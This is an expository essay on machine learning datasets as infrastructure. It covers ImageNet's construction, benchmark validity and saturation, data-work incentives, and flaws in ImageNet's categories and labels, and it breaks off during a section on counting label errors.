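# Machine learning datasets as infrastructure: documentation, reuse and faults inherited from data collection

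## Datasets, tasks and benchmarks

A machine learning dataset is a collection of examples, often paired with labels, that people use to train or test a model. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (Ciston, 2025) compares a model to a very complex formula with millions or billions of numbers, which training adjusts until the outputs match the desired ones. A model's rule for telling dogs from cats, for example, comes from the examples rather than from a person, so anything odd about the examples can end up in the rule.

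Many researchers who train models never collect data. They download a dataset that someone else made, perhaps years earlier and for another purpose, then trim it, relabel it or merge it with others and share the result. It is often hard to find out how the original was made. Since about 2018, researchers have proposed standard documents to accompany datasets, and some also argue that a widely shared dataset needs an owner, regular upkeep and a plan for withdrawing it.

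### Making an image dataset

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that a group at Princeton University released in 2009. It is a useful example because its makers documented how they built it and much later work depends on it.

*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) took its categories from WordNet, an existing database of English that puts synonyms in one entry and arranges the entries as a tree, with husky under working dog and working dog under dog. WordNet had about 80,000 noun entries, and Deng and colleagues planned to illustrate most of them with 500 to 1,000 clean photographs each. Before anyone looked at a photograph, they had therefore settled which distinctions the dataset could record.

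For each category, they sent the synonyms to several image search engines. These return at most about a thousand results per query, so they also searched for variants, such as "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" as well as "whippet", and translated the words into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced more than 10,000 candidate photographs per category on average. Only about one search result in ten matched the category, and people had to remove the rest.

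Fei-Fei and Deng (2017) recall in *Where have we been?*, a set of slides about the project, that the group first turned to undergraduates. With 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidate images in each, three people checking every image and a speed of two images a second, the work would take some 600 million seconds, or 19 years for one person working nonstop. The group also considered having software do part of the sorting, but a machine-sorted dataset can only match the best algorithms of its day, and they wanted to improve on those. They eventually paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. About 49,000 people in 167 countries took part between 2007 and 2010.

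Workers saw a category's definition, a link to Wikipedia and a batch of candidate images, and marked the images that showed an object in that category. They made mistakes, and they disagreed with each other, especially over narrow categories. Deng and colleagues therefore had at least ten workers vote on an initial sample of images in each category, and used the results to estimate how reliable fewer votes would be. Two votes for and one against meant an 85% chance that an image showed a cat, but only a 68% chance that it showed a Burmese cat. Workers kept voting on each remaining image until the estimate passed a fixed threshold. Independent checkers judged 99.7% of the images correct in a sample of categories, all of them mammals or vehicles.

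ImageNet's first release held 3.2 million photographs in 5,247 categories, free for anyone to use. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that by August 2014 it had grown to 14 million photographs in nearly 22,000 categories. The part that became famous is a much smaller set of 1,000 categories, used in a yearly contest that ImageNet's makers ran from 2010. In the first year they picked the categories at random and removed obscure ones. In 2011 they dropped categories such as "New Zealand beach", because contestants now also had to mark where in the photograph the object was. In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with breeds of dog, to test whether models could make fine distinctions, and did not change the list after that.

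Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out in *Datasets*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, that researchers who say "ImageNet" usually mean the subset used in a 2012 contest. It has 118 categories of dog and three of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. The contest organisers' interests went on to shape models that other people built for quite different purposes.

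The ImageNet contest attracted researchers from across computer vision. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), AlexNet, a neural network (a model built from many layers of simple numerical units), beat its rivals by about 11 percentage points in 2012, and the best reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. ImageNet's makers stopped running the contest in 2017 and handed it over to Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions. The ImageNet website stayed at Stanford University.

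### Describing a task and defining it by examples

The usual vocabulary for datasets, tasks and benchmarks comes from the computational linguist David Schlangen. His *Targeting the Benchmark* (2020) was about language, and *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2021) extended his terms to machine learning in general. A task is a kind of input, a kind of output and the intended relation between them. Schlangen calls a description of the relation in words intensional, for example "the input is a recording of speech and the output is a transcript of it". A dataset is what he calls an extensional description, a set of input-output pairs that exemplify the relation.

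Training uses a dataset's labelled pairs, not the written description of the task, so it gives the model no information about any part of the task that the pairs leave out. Somebody also has to turn the description into instructions for the people doing the labelling, and this can change the task. ImageNet's task is roughly "name the object in this photograph", but its workers only said whether a photograph matched a category that a search query had already suggested, which is easier than naming the object.

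A target label is the answer that a dataset records for an example. Much of the literature calls it "ground truth" or the "gold standard" instead. Paullada and colleagues avoid both terms because they see the label as only what training pushes a model to reproduce, which need not be objective or true to reality. They seem to have come to this position gradually, as they still wrote of "gold" labels, in inverted commas, in the first version of the survey, posted eleven months earlier (Paullada and colleagues, 2020).

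Schlangen separates two checks on how well a dataset represents its task. Verifying a dataset means checking whether each input-output pair is correct, given the task's description in words. Validating it means arguing that the pairs, taken together, represent the task fairly. A thousand accurate captions of giraffe photographs would pass verification but fail validation if the task was describing images in general. ImageNet's 99.7% is a verification figure. Most problems arise in validation, which has no comparable standard procedure.

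One can also test a dataset by withholding essential input from the model. In visual question answering, a model answers a question about a photograph. Soon after the first large dataset for this task came out, researchers found that models that never saw the photographs did competitively on it, because too many of the answers could be guessed from the questions alone. The fault was in the dataset's examples, which did not match the task as described, and a second group then built a more balanced dataset for the same task.

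A benchmark is a dataset and a scoring rule that a research community uses to compare models. Paullada and colleagues, again following Schlangen, give two reasons for using a task as a benchmark. The task may correspond directly to a use, such as transcribing speech, in which case the examples should resemble the inputs a working system will receive. Or success may be a sign of some broader ability, which needs more justification. Schlangen reconstructs the argument that researchers usually leave unstated: doing the task requires certain capabilities, and competent speakers of a language have those capabilities, so a model that does the task well is a step towards modelling competent language use. The first premise is the weak one. People may need to understand a photograph to answer questions about it, but a program may not, as shown by the models that answered without being given the photograph.

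### Training data, test data and scores

A model that had memorised its examples would score perfectly on them, so researchers divide a dataset into parts. They build the model with the training data and score it on test data that played no part in building it. They often keep a third part, the validation data, for trying out design choices. The 2012 ImageNet contest had about 1.28 million training photographs, 50,000 validation photographs and 100,000 test photographs. The organisers withheld the test labels and did the scoring on their own server.

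The score is usually an average. If the test data hold n examples with inputs xᵢ and target labels yᵢ, the error of a model f is

error(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ is the scoring rule, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The yᵢ in the formula are target labels, so the error measures disagreement with whoever did the labelling. ImageNet's rule gave each model five guesses per photograph, and Freiesleben and Zezulka show how odd the results can be. For a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan count as correct. Standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign and Irish terrier count as an error, though all five would be reasonable for a picture of a dog in a street.

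A test score is a fair estimate of how a model would do on new examples from the same population as the test data, provided the test examples are independent of the model, drawn separately from that single population, and numerous enough. The score does not estimate how the model would do on photographs from anywhere else.

Datasets also affect people who never download them. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers often start from a pre-trained model, which has already been trained on a big dataset, and train it further on a smaller dataset of their own. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of a model trained on ImageNet that a developer adapts to recognise other species or builds into a system that writes captions. Fei-Fei and Deng remarked in 2017 that most such work still used about a million of ImageNet's 15 million images. A developer who works this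 way may not know that their model depends on the choices behind the 1,000 categories, including those for dogs.

Money was part of the original reason for requiring researchers to use the same data. By the mid-1980s artificial intelligence had fallen short of what was promised, and funders had grown wary. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had a standards institute create shared speech datasets and judged his programme by the scores on them. Researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

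There is also a technical reason to share a dataset. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing models on it. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14%, a loss that Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan equate to about five years of progress in the field. The cause seems to have been small differences in collection, notably in how many workers had to agree before a photograph was included. If scores change this much even when the procedure is carefully copied, two laboratories that each gathered their own photographs could not tell whether a higher score came from a better model or an easier test. A shared dataset removes that doubt, but it makes everyone's results depend on one group's decisions.

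However, the models ranked in almost the same order on the new test set as on the old one. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite several later studies with the same pattern, including one in which six learning algorithms that had improved performance on ImageNet brought similar gains on a different image dataset. They conclude that ImageNet scores support claims about which model is better but are weak evidence of how good any model is.

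### The survey by Paullada and colleagues

*Data and its (dis)contents* brought together the criticisms of these practices, reviewing work mostly on images and language under three themes. Amandalynne Paullada and Emily M. Bender, linguists at the University of Washington, wrote it with Inioluwa Deborah Raji, then at the Mozilla Foundation, and Emily Denton and Alex Hanna, then at Google Research.

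The theme of design covers whom a dataset represents, what accidental cues it contains, whether its task makes sense, and how carefully people labelled and described it. Inspection covers manual and automatic ways of finding and repairing faults afterwards. The artist Everest Pipkin, for example, spent hundreds of hours watching every clip in a video dataset from MIT and found footage of assault and death. Automatic methods include algorithms that pick out examples a model can get right too easily. Repairs can also fail. One reshuffled version of the visual question answering data, meant to defeat shortcuts, was easy to solve with randomly generated answers. The last theme, culture, covers the fixation on benchmark scores, the storage and reuse of data about people, the pay and conditions of labellers, and the law.

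The thesis is that the field's apparent progress "may rest on faulty foundations". In the 2020 version, the phrase meant only that high benchmark scores, some of them called "super-human", might not reflect the abilities the benchmarks were supposed to measure. By 2021 it also referred to the harm to society from the way people develop and use datasets. A dataset can have either problem without the other.

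The evidence for the first charge is mixed. It is strong for several language tasks, where models did well on inputs from which researchers had removed the information needed to answer. For image classification, the stable rankings suggest that much of the progress was real, although a 3.57% error rate does not measure how well machines recognise objects in general. The rankings have no bearing on the second charge. A survey of critical papers can establish that a fault exists and recurs, but it is a poor guide to what share of datasets have it.

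Paullada and colleagues doubt that fixing datasets one at a time will be enough, calling it a "Sisyphean task". They ask for a change in the field's habits and incentives, but don't detail what dataset makers should do differently in their daily work. Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2020) address that practical side in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*. The eight authors, all at Google, include Denton and Hanna. They want makers to produce documents at every stage of a dataset's development, with named people responsible for each, and to plan for its maintenance from the start. They reason that a dataset is infrastructure, a shared base that other work depends on and that users seldom notice until it fails.

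## What it means to call a dataset infrastructure

Hutchinson and colleagues use the word "infrastructure" in two senses. In the technical sense, infrastructure is a component that other systems need and use through a standard interface. A program that trains an image classifier requires photographs and target labels in a known format, and anyone can run it on another dataset in the same format. Models depend so closely on their training data that people often treat the two as one thing, for instance when they find a bias in a model's answers and conclude that the data must contain it.

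The other sense comes from infrastructure studies, a field that examines the networks, standards and forms people rely on without thinking about them. In this sense, a dataset is infrastructure because it gives people a way to see and classify part of the world. For example, anyone who trains a model on the ImageNet contest data adopts its categories, which include 118 kinds of dog and three kinds of person, even if they never read the list.

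It helps to distinguish technical faults from problems of classification because they need different repairs. Version numbers and automatic tests can deal with a corrupt file or a changed format, but they can't determine how many categories a dataset should sort people into.

### When a dataset becomes infrastructure

A widely used definition of the second sense came from a study of a failed project. In *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, Star and Ruhleder (1996) studied the Worm Community System, software for sharing results among some 1,400 biologists who worked on the same species of worm. Over three years they interviewed and observed more than 100 of these biologists in 25 laboratories. Most said they liked the system, which other biologists had helped design, but most had not signed on to it, and many turned to the early World Wide Web instead.

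Star and Ruhleder concluded that something becomes infrastructure for particular people only when they rely on it in their work. The water supply is infrastructure for a cook, who uses it without a thought, but not for a plumber, who works on it directly. Star and Ruhleder therefore ask when something is infrastructure, rather than what infrastructure is. By this definition, ImageNet became infrastructure only after its release, as researchers organised their work around it.

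Hutchinson and colleagues want makers to plan for maintenance from the start, which is difficult because nobody can know at release which datasets other people will depend on. The worm biologists' software also shows that intending to build infrastructure is not enough. A maker could still write a short plan at the start and spend more on maintenance as use grows. That is less than Hutchinson and colleagues ask for, but it seems more realistic for the many datasets that nobody else ever uses.

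Star and Ruhleder list eight properties of infrastructure, and Star and Geoffrey Bowker later added a ninth, piecemeal repair. ImageNet has most of them.

| Property | Meaning | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddedness | It sits inside other tools and arrangements | Pre-trained models carry what they learned from it into captioning and other systems |
| Transparency | People can use it without rebuilding it for each task | Researchers download it instead of collecting photographs |
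| Reach | It extends beyond one event or site | Laboratories have used it since 2009 |
| Learned as part of membership | Newcomers learn to take it for granted | People in the field say "ImageNet" and mean one contest subset |
| Links with conventions | It shapes a community's habits, and they shape it | Organisers added dog breeds to suit a research interest, and later users inherited them |
| Embodied standards | It connects to other tools in standard ways | It has fixed categories, fixed data splits and a standard scoring rule |
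| Installed base | It grows on something older and inherits its limits | The categories come from WordNet |
| Visible on breakdown | People notice it when it fails | This is only partly true |
| Piecemeal repair | People change it in parts, never all at once | An update dealt with the categories of people |

"Transparency" here means that people use infrastructure without noticing it, which is nearly the opposite of the openness that Hutchinson and colleagues ask for.

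Datasets least resemble other infrastructure in how they break down. Traffic stops when a bridge washes out, but a dataset with bad labels can still be downloaded, and a model trained on it still gets a score. Hutchinson and colleagues note that critics did not identify some of ImageNet's problems until 2019. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) describes the original categories of people as one such problem, which a later update addressed. The fault remained through a decade of ordinary use, until somebody looked for it. This makes regular inspection more important, since users can't be expected to notice that anything is wrong.

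ImageNet is widely used. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports that the original paper had over 76,000 citations by November 2024, and *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) still uses the 1,000-category version for large-scale experiments. But ImageNet may be unusual. If researchers discard most benchmarks within a few years, it is odd to call them infrastructure, which is expected to last.

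There is some evidence for this objection. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text-only benchmarks for language models, and called a benchmark saturated when it could no longer separate the best ones. They took the gap between the best and fifth-best scores and divided it by its standard error, the amount of noise to expect from a test set of limited size. They then turned the result, R, into an index:

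saturation = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the five models tie and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. For 29 of the 60 benchmarks it was at least 0.7, which corresponds to a gap of no more than about 0.6 standard errors.

That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues treated test set size. To stop very large test sets from dominating, they treated a set of n questions as if it had only √n, which makes the noise look larger. Using the real n hardly changed the order of the benchmarks, but it moved about four in five of them to a different band of the five-band index. Saturation was more common among benchmarks over five years old (54.5%) than among those up to two years old (42.9%), but the trend was too weak to rule out chance.

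People can keep using a benchmark after it saturates. Researchers still report results on ImageNet, for example, even though most new models score near the ceiling. Rapid turnover is a reason not to budget for decades of upkeep on every benchmark. It is also a reason for makers to decide in advance how they will revise or retire a benchmark once it stops separating the best models, as Akhtar and colleagues recommend.

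A dataset also differs from a road in that copying it costs almost nothing. Roads usually get a maintenance budget because they wear out with use, and one repair serves every driver. Datasets don't wear out, so that reason seems to be missing. Hutchinson and colleagues accept part of this argument and describe benchmarks as a "comedy of the commons". Unlike a shared pasture, which suffers when more people graze animals on it, a benchmark gains value with each user because every new result gives the others something to compare with.

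When people can copy a dataset freely, a correction to the original does not reach the copies they already have. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that nobody can delete every copy of a dataset once its makers have shared it, and conclude that makers should control sharing tightly where people may need to contest the data. Datasets also go out of date as the world changes. In these respects a dataset is more like a software library, which has numbered versions and a known maintainer, than a road, and most of Hutchinson and colleagues' proposals come from software engineering.

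### From dependence to upkeep

The argument of Hutchinson and colleagues has roughly these steps:

1. Models depend on shared datasets.
2. When a shared dataset works, its users stop noticing it.
3. Work that nobody notices gets little credit.
4. People document such work poorly, and poor documentation lowers its standing further.
5. Datasets therefore need named owners, written records and money for upkeep.

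The first step is hard to dispute. The step from invisibility to low value needs more support, since learning algorithms are just as invisible to people who use the finished product, yet researchers win prizes for them. Hutchinson and colleagues recognise this difficulty and answer it by describing how benchmarks work. Because everyone uses the same data, researchers explain the algorithm they changed, and the dataset seems to need no explanation. In their words, "the 'fixed' becomes the 'taken for granted'". Undervalued datasets are then poorly documented, and users who can't see how much work and judgement went into a dataset value it even less.

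As evidence of low standing, they say that papers solely about datasets rarely get through review at the leading conferences, that datasets lack version control and permanent identifiers, and that the main textbooks hardly mention data. *Bringing the People Back In* (Denton, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) makes the same complaint about textbooks and cites a 2016 deep learning textbook. That complaint is now dated. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, explains how ImageNet was built and discusses the hidden labour of the people who labelled it. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) has a shorter account of the same process.

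ImageNet shows that creating a dataset can earn credit, since few papers in the field have been cited more, but the credit came late. According to *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* (2021), senior colleagues at Princeton discouraged Fei-Fei Li from attempting the project, and funders rejected her applications for federal money. The citations also reward creating the dataset rather than maintaining it. Hutchinson and colleagues observe that money for creating infrastructure is easier to find than money for maintaining it, and that much successful maintenance has no visible result except that things keep working.

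A dataset that nobody relies on can safely go unmaintained, so the case for maintaining a dataset also depends on the harm that neglect would cause. Hutchinson and colleagues advise against creating a dataset if its makers can neither maintain it nor accept the risk of leaving it unmaintained. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't help dataset makers estimate that risk. Hutchinson and colleagues also propose five documents, one for each stage of development, and say that the costs and benefits of such documents need more empirical study.

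### Interviews about data work

The most detailed evidence that people undervalue data work comes from *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021), which reports interviews with 53 people building AI systems in areas such as cancer diagnosis, crop disease, lending and wildlife protection. The interviews took place between May and July 2020 and lasted about 75 minutes each. Of the participants, 23 worked in or on projects in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East or West Africa. Most worked at startups or large companies.

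Sambasivan and colleagues looked for what they call data cascades, in which a problem with the data causes a chain of further problems that people notice only later. They counted at least one cascade in the accounts of 92% of participants and two or more in 45.3%. Some cascades went unnoticed for two or three years. The researchers traced the cascades to four causes, and a participant could report more than one cause.

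The most common cause of cascades, reported by 54.7% of participants, was a physical world less orderly than the training data. Models for detecting eye disease were trained on clean images and failed in use when images had small specks of dust. Another cause, reported by 43.4%, was developers making decisions about a subject they did not know well. One team built a model to predict where poachers would strike, but didn't learn that its data left out most attacks until patrollers objected.

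Conflicting rewards accounted for cascades in 32.1% of interviews. A startup founder recalled a community health worker in India who had stopped bothering to collect good data because the pay was the same either way. The least common cause, at 20.8%, was poor documentation between organisations. A robotics team lost four months of medical data after collaborators changed how they organised it without understanding the context. In another project, the field notes recorded even the time of a lunch break, and that entry saved a large part of a dataset when the team had to track down a fault.

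Participants gave three reasons: publications about models led to jobs and prestige, improvements to data were hard to show, and clients would not pay for careful collection. The phrase in the title comes from a participant who worked in healthcare in India. Participants knew that data quality mattered, and many cared deeply about the communities they served, so more awareness alone would probably not have fixed the problem.

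This is persuasive evidence about attitudes and incentives, but the 92% figure warrants more caution. Sambasivan and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts and professional networks, and the interviews were about data problems. The researchers couldn't watch anyone work because of the pandemic, and they had no comparison group of teams that rewarded data work well.

The study only partly fits the argument about shared datasets, since some 74% of participants had collected data from scratch, often because no suitable dataset existed. Data work had low status in these projects even without a fixed benchmark, so competition on benchmarks can't be the whole explanation, although the prestige of models in research may well have spread to industry. More participants described trouble from the physical world (29 people) than from poor documentation (11). For most of the 29, monitoring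 and repair after launch would probably have helped more than a fuller account of how the team had gathered its data, so the interviews support spending on upkeep more strongly than writing documentation.

### Teaching data, company logs and generated data

The concept of infrastructure fits ImageNet easily, but it fits some other datasets less well, including small ones used for teaching. *Dive into Deep Learning* notes that most research in the 1990s relied on tiny datasets, such as those in the public UCI archive. Courses still use data of this kind. Participants in a study by Sambasivan and colleagues said they had trained on tidy examples and had never learned to collect or clean data.

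Such a dataset is infrastructure in Star and Ruhleder's sense, because people encounter it when they join the field and it shapes what they expect data to look like. It is hardly infrastructure in the technical sense, since few working systems depend on it. It needs a stable copy, a page explaining where the values came from, and perhaps a warning that real data are messier. A full set of documents, each with its own owner, would be excessive.

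A company's logs are a running record of what its users click, watch or buy. The company may retrain its models on them continually, so they are clearly infrastructure in the technical sense. But there is no finished collection to describe, and a description of last month's records would soon be out of date. Hutchinson and colleagues accept that such a dataset cannot be treated as a static object. The automated steps that select and process the records define the dataset, and the company has to test and monitor those steps.

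Logs also make it easy to avoid responsibility. A company can blame a bad result on its users' behaviour, even though somebody chose to train the model on that behaviour. Hutchinson and colleagues call this using data as a scapegoat, and want developers to write down and justify that choice. The model may also have influenced the behaviour, because users can only click on what it shows them.

When a language model generates a dataset, the infrastructure can be the model rather than the dataset. Suppose a developer uses a language model to generate 100,000 questions with answers, trains a second model on them and then deletes them. Nobody comes to rely on that dataset, but the developer does rely on the first model, which can generate more data when needed. The first model is therefore the one that needs an owner and a record.

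If the developer publishes the questions and other people build on them, the dataset becomes infrastructure as other datasets do. Its installed base is the model that wrote the questions and everything that went into training that model. The provenance record has to give the model's name and version and the developer's instructions to it, whereas the record for an older dataset would have described the labellers. Hutchinson and colleagues advise dataset makers to understand and document the properties of the generating model, which is difficult when the model's developer keeps the training data secret.

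### Who decides what a dataset contains

Software engineering offers good advice on versions and testing, but its vocabulary can make political choices look technical. Hutchinson and colleagues cite research on predictive policing in the United States that found the underlying data reflected racially discriminatory and corrupt police work. A police department could write a careful specification for such a dataset, name an owner, and pass every test it had set, and the data would still reflect that police work.

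Hutchinson and colleagues anticipate this objection and reject the idea that engineering is ever "purely technical". In their view, engineers are accountable for the goals they help to achieve, including goals that other people set. They also want makers to consult everyone with a stake in a dataset before collecting it. If those people disagree, an authority can decide or the parties can negotiate until they agree. Hutchinson and colleagues describe the trade-off between these options without choosing one. They divide accountability into giving information, discussing it and imposing consequences, and concentrate on the first. The objection therefore partly stands, because a good record helps people to challenge a dataset but doesn't give them the power to change it.

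Denton and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the proposal by Hutchinson's group, start with the politics of datasets. They want researchers to trace how a dataset came to be the way it is, a method they call genealogy after the philosopher Michel Foucault. They argue that once a dataset is established, people forget that its makers could have chosen differently and come to treat it as neutral. They compare benchmarks to the fruit fly, which biologists study because it is cheap and easy to handle. A convenient dataset can likewise stand in for a more complicated problem, and researchers may forget how much the two differ.

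Denton and colleagues propose studying how makers explain their decisions, what circumstances shaped a dataset, how some benchmarks acquire authority, and how people in laboratories handle data from day to day. Studying daily practice requires watching people at work, because makers often leave no record of their assumptions and compromises. Denton and colleagues want to make datasets contestable, and they warn that seeing inside a system is of little use to people who have no way to change it.

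*On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* applies this method to ImageNet by analysing fifteen texts, including papers and talks by its makers, a news report and later work by other researchers. It identifies a belief in accumulating ever more data, an assumption that computation can determine what an image means, and a habit of leaving the labellers' work out of sight. None of the texts is by a labeller, mainly because hardly any such texts exist.

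A close reading of selected texts can show that ImageNet's makers had alternatives, but not how many of its users think of it as neutral. The method also depends on written sources, and ImageNet's makers were unusually open about how they worked. Historians would have much less to read for most datasets, so this kind of criticism needs the records that Hutchinson and colleagues want makers to keep.

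Calling a dataset infrastructure may also strengthen whoever controls it. Star and Ruhleder warned in 1996, when governments were talking about "national information infrastructures", that loose use of the word could lead to "de facto standardization of a single, powerful group's agenda". In machine learning, Denton and colleagues describe research agendas that centre on a small set of datasets, and methods that need computing power found only in large technology companies and major universities. If a dataset needs an owner, full records and a maintenance budget to be considered respectable, those companies and universities will find it easiest to comply.

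Hutchinson and colleagues at Google acknowledge that large firms can store data securely more easily than academic laboratories can. They point the laboratories to shared repositories such as Harvard's Dataverse. Using one would cut the cost of storing files, but a laboratory would still have to pay someone to answer complaints and correct labels. The researchers also support holding public hearings and involving randomly chosen citizens in decisions about data. Such arrangements could let a rich institution pay for a dataset's upkeep without giving it final authority over the categories.

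## Faults fixed at collection: categories, labels, sampling and consent

Anyone who gathers a dataset has to choose its categories, find examples, label them and decide whether to ask the people in them for permission. Later users rarely revisit these choices, so a mistake can last as long as the dataset does. ImageNet is the best-studied case, because several groups re-examined its construction between 2019 and 2021. Their error counts are dated, since they concern a 2009 dataset and image classifiers from about 2020, but the same mistakes are still easy to make.

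### Categories copied from WordNet

ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database of English that dates from the 1980s. Like other dictionaries, WordNet includes insults for good reason, but they are unsuitable as labels for photographs of people. ImageNet's makers knew this in 2009 and dropped every entry whose definition contained a warning such as "offensive" or "slur", but many insulting entries had no such warning and stayed in.

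The full dataset had 2,832 categories of people, which held about 8% of its images. In 2019 the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen went through these categories. Their essay *Excavating AI* describes a child in sunglasses labelled "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person" and a sleeping airline passenger labelled "snob". They also trained a model on the person categories alone and put it online as ImageNet Roulette, where visitors could upload a photograph and see how the model labelled them. The site showed what the labels could do, but it did not measure how models in ordinary use behaved. The other labels probably stayed public for ten years because most researchers worked with the contest subset, which had only three categories of people.

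ImageNet's own team was already examining the same categories. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) had twelve graduate students flag any category that was offensive in itself or could offend if misapplied, such as a religion or sexual orientation. The students flagged 1,593 categories, which held 600,040 images. Crowdworkers then rated how easily they could picture each of the other 1,239 categories, on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 158 scored 4 or higher.

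The low scores point to a separate fault, which is that some labels, such as "philanthropist", can't be judged from a photograph. Workers approved these images anyway. Yang and colleagues suggest that people tend to answer yes when asked whether a picture contains a given thing, and that with so many candidates a few will always get through. Search engines also return the most distinctive pictures for a word, so workers can end up approving stereotypes. A search for "Bahamian", for example, brings up people in traditional costume.

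Test scores don't reliably expose a category that can't be identified from a photograph. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on 143 of the person categories, and it recognised "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, 89% of the time. The images were largely of ancient artefacts, some with no person in them, and were easy to distinguish from images in the other categories. The ratings of how easily people can picture each category have flaws too. "Daughter" got a perfect 5, presumably because people can easily imagine a daughter, although no photograph identifies one.

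### How far the repair went

The dates suggest that the removal of these images was not a response to Crawford and Paglen, although Paullada and colleagues describe it as one. According to a statement by the ImageNet team, it had disabled downloads of the full dataset in January 2019 and submitted its study for review that August. Crawford and Paglen did make the problem public. In a reply that The Art Newspaper (2019) quoted that September, they welcomed the planned removals but doubted how far "technical de-biasing" could resolve the deeper issues.

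The full dataset was available again by March 2021, when ImageNet (2021) announced a redesigned website. The new version left out 2,674 categories of people and about a million images. However, many photographs originally had more than one label. Luccioni and Crawford found 25,593 images from the 2011 version that had lost one label but remained under another, including some from "cover girl" that were now under "G-string". The team had reviewed the category names, a task small enough for a dozen people, but had not reviewed the photographs.

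Luccioni and Crawford also object to the categories that survived, such as "friend" and "stranger", which describe a relation that no picture can show. They conclude that labelling people's identity from their appearance is wrong in principle and that no filter will fix it. This argument is convincing for "stranger" but weaker for "trumpeter" or "basketball player", where the photograph shows what the person is doing. Even for these categories, Yang and colleagues wonder whether it would be better to label the activity than the person.

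The repair reached few users. Luccioni and Crawford checked 65 image models in a popular public library, all trained on some version of the large ImageNet. Only one was trained on the 2021 version, although 20 of the models were newer than it. Another 24 were trained on the 2011 version, which the official website no longer offered, and most of the rest on copies that Google or Microsoft had made for themselves. The survey, done by 2023, covered only one library, and nobody knows what commercial developers used.

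### Photographs from search engines

Search engines also determined which pictures of beekeepers, mothers and brides entered the dataset. Yang and colleagues note that nearly all the beekeepers appear with bees and nearly all the mothers with children. They cite earlier studies showing that most images in the contest subset came from Europe and the United States, and that models trained on them did worse on pictures from elsewhere. Paullada and colleagues mention a similar imbalance in text, where a standard dataset for working out which words refer to the same person contains few female pronouns.

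Users tend to miss a sampling fault because the test data usually come from the same source as the training data. If photographs from Kenya are missing from both, a model's failure on such photographs does not lower its test score.

Repair is difficult for a similar reason. Yang and colleagues had workers record the apparent gender, skin colour and age of the people pictured in the remaining categories, and planned a web tool that would filter a category to whatever balance a user wanted. But filtering can't add photographs that the search engines never returned.

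Even dataset makers who try to avoid these faults run into them. For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues interviewed 30 people who had each built at least one dataset with fairness in mind. One found plenty of images from India, Japan and the United States but struggled to find any from African and Middle Eastern countries. Collecting new ones there might mean handing out smartphones and hiring staff on the ground. Another described how filters meant to improve the quality of text removed African-American vernacular. A third offered medical experts $75 or $100 an hour to label scans and still had difficulty recruiting them. Makers with less interest in fairness will presumably do no better.

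### One label per photograph

ImageNet's workers only confirmed labels that came from search queries. They never saw the list of other categories and had instructions to ignore any other objects in the picture.

In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues tested how ImageNet's collection procedure affected its labels. They took 10,000 photographs from the validation data, ten per category. Because workers could not sensibly choose among 1,000 categories, the researchers first collected the top five predictions from each of ten models, which together with the original label gave about 14 candidates per photograph. Workers judged each candidate on its own, as in the original procedure, and this usually left fewer than five. A new group of workers then saw the remaining candidates side by side, chose one label for each object, and identified the main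 object.

More than a fifth of the photographs (2,156) contained objects from at least two categories. In 650 of those, most workers chose a main object other than the one in the ImageNet label. The count is probably too low, because an object that none of the ten models predicted never became a candidate.

Models still often gave the official label for these 650 photographs, far more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random. One category is "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, and its photographs often show a soldier whose uniform is more prominent than the helmet. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that models learn that military uniforms are common in pictures labelled "pickelhaube", but that these helmets are not common in pictures labelled "military uniform". This raises a model's score without making it better at recognising the main object in a picture.

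The same fault can also make models look worse than they are. Models were about ten points less accurate on photographs with several objects, but nearly all of that loss disappeared when naming any of the objects counted as correct.

The check by workers was also weak. Workers accepted another label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40% of the photographs. Few people can tell apart the 24 breeds of terrier in the contest subset, and some categories overlap, such as "rifle" and "assault rifle". No model did much better than chance on the most confusing pairs of categories.

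### Counting the wrong labels

A larger count followed a year later. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they had a model estimate, for each example, the probability of every possible label, and ranked the examples by

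margin = p(recorded label) − highest p(any other label)

A strongly negative margin means the model scores a different label much higher than the recorded one. Five workers then reviewed each suspect, or a sample of them in the two largest datasets. The researchers counted an error if fewer than three of the five supported the recorded label. About half of the suspects reviewed were errors by this standard.

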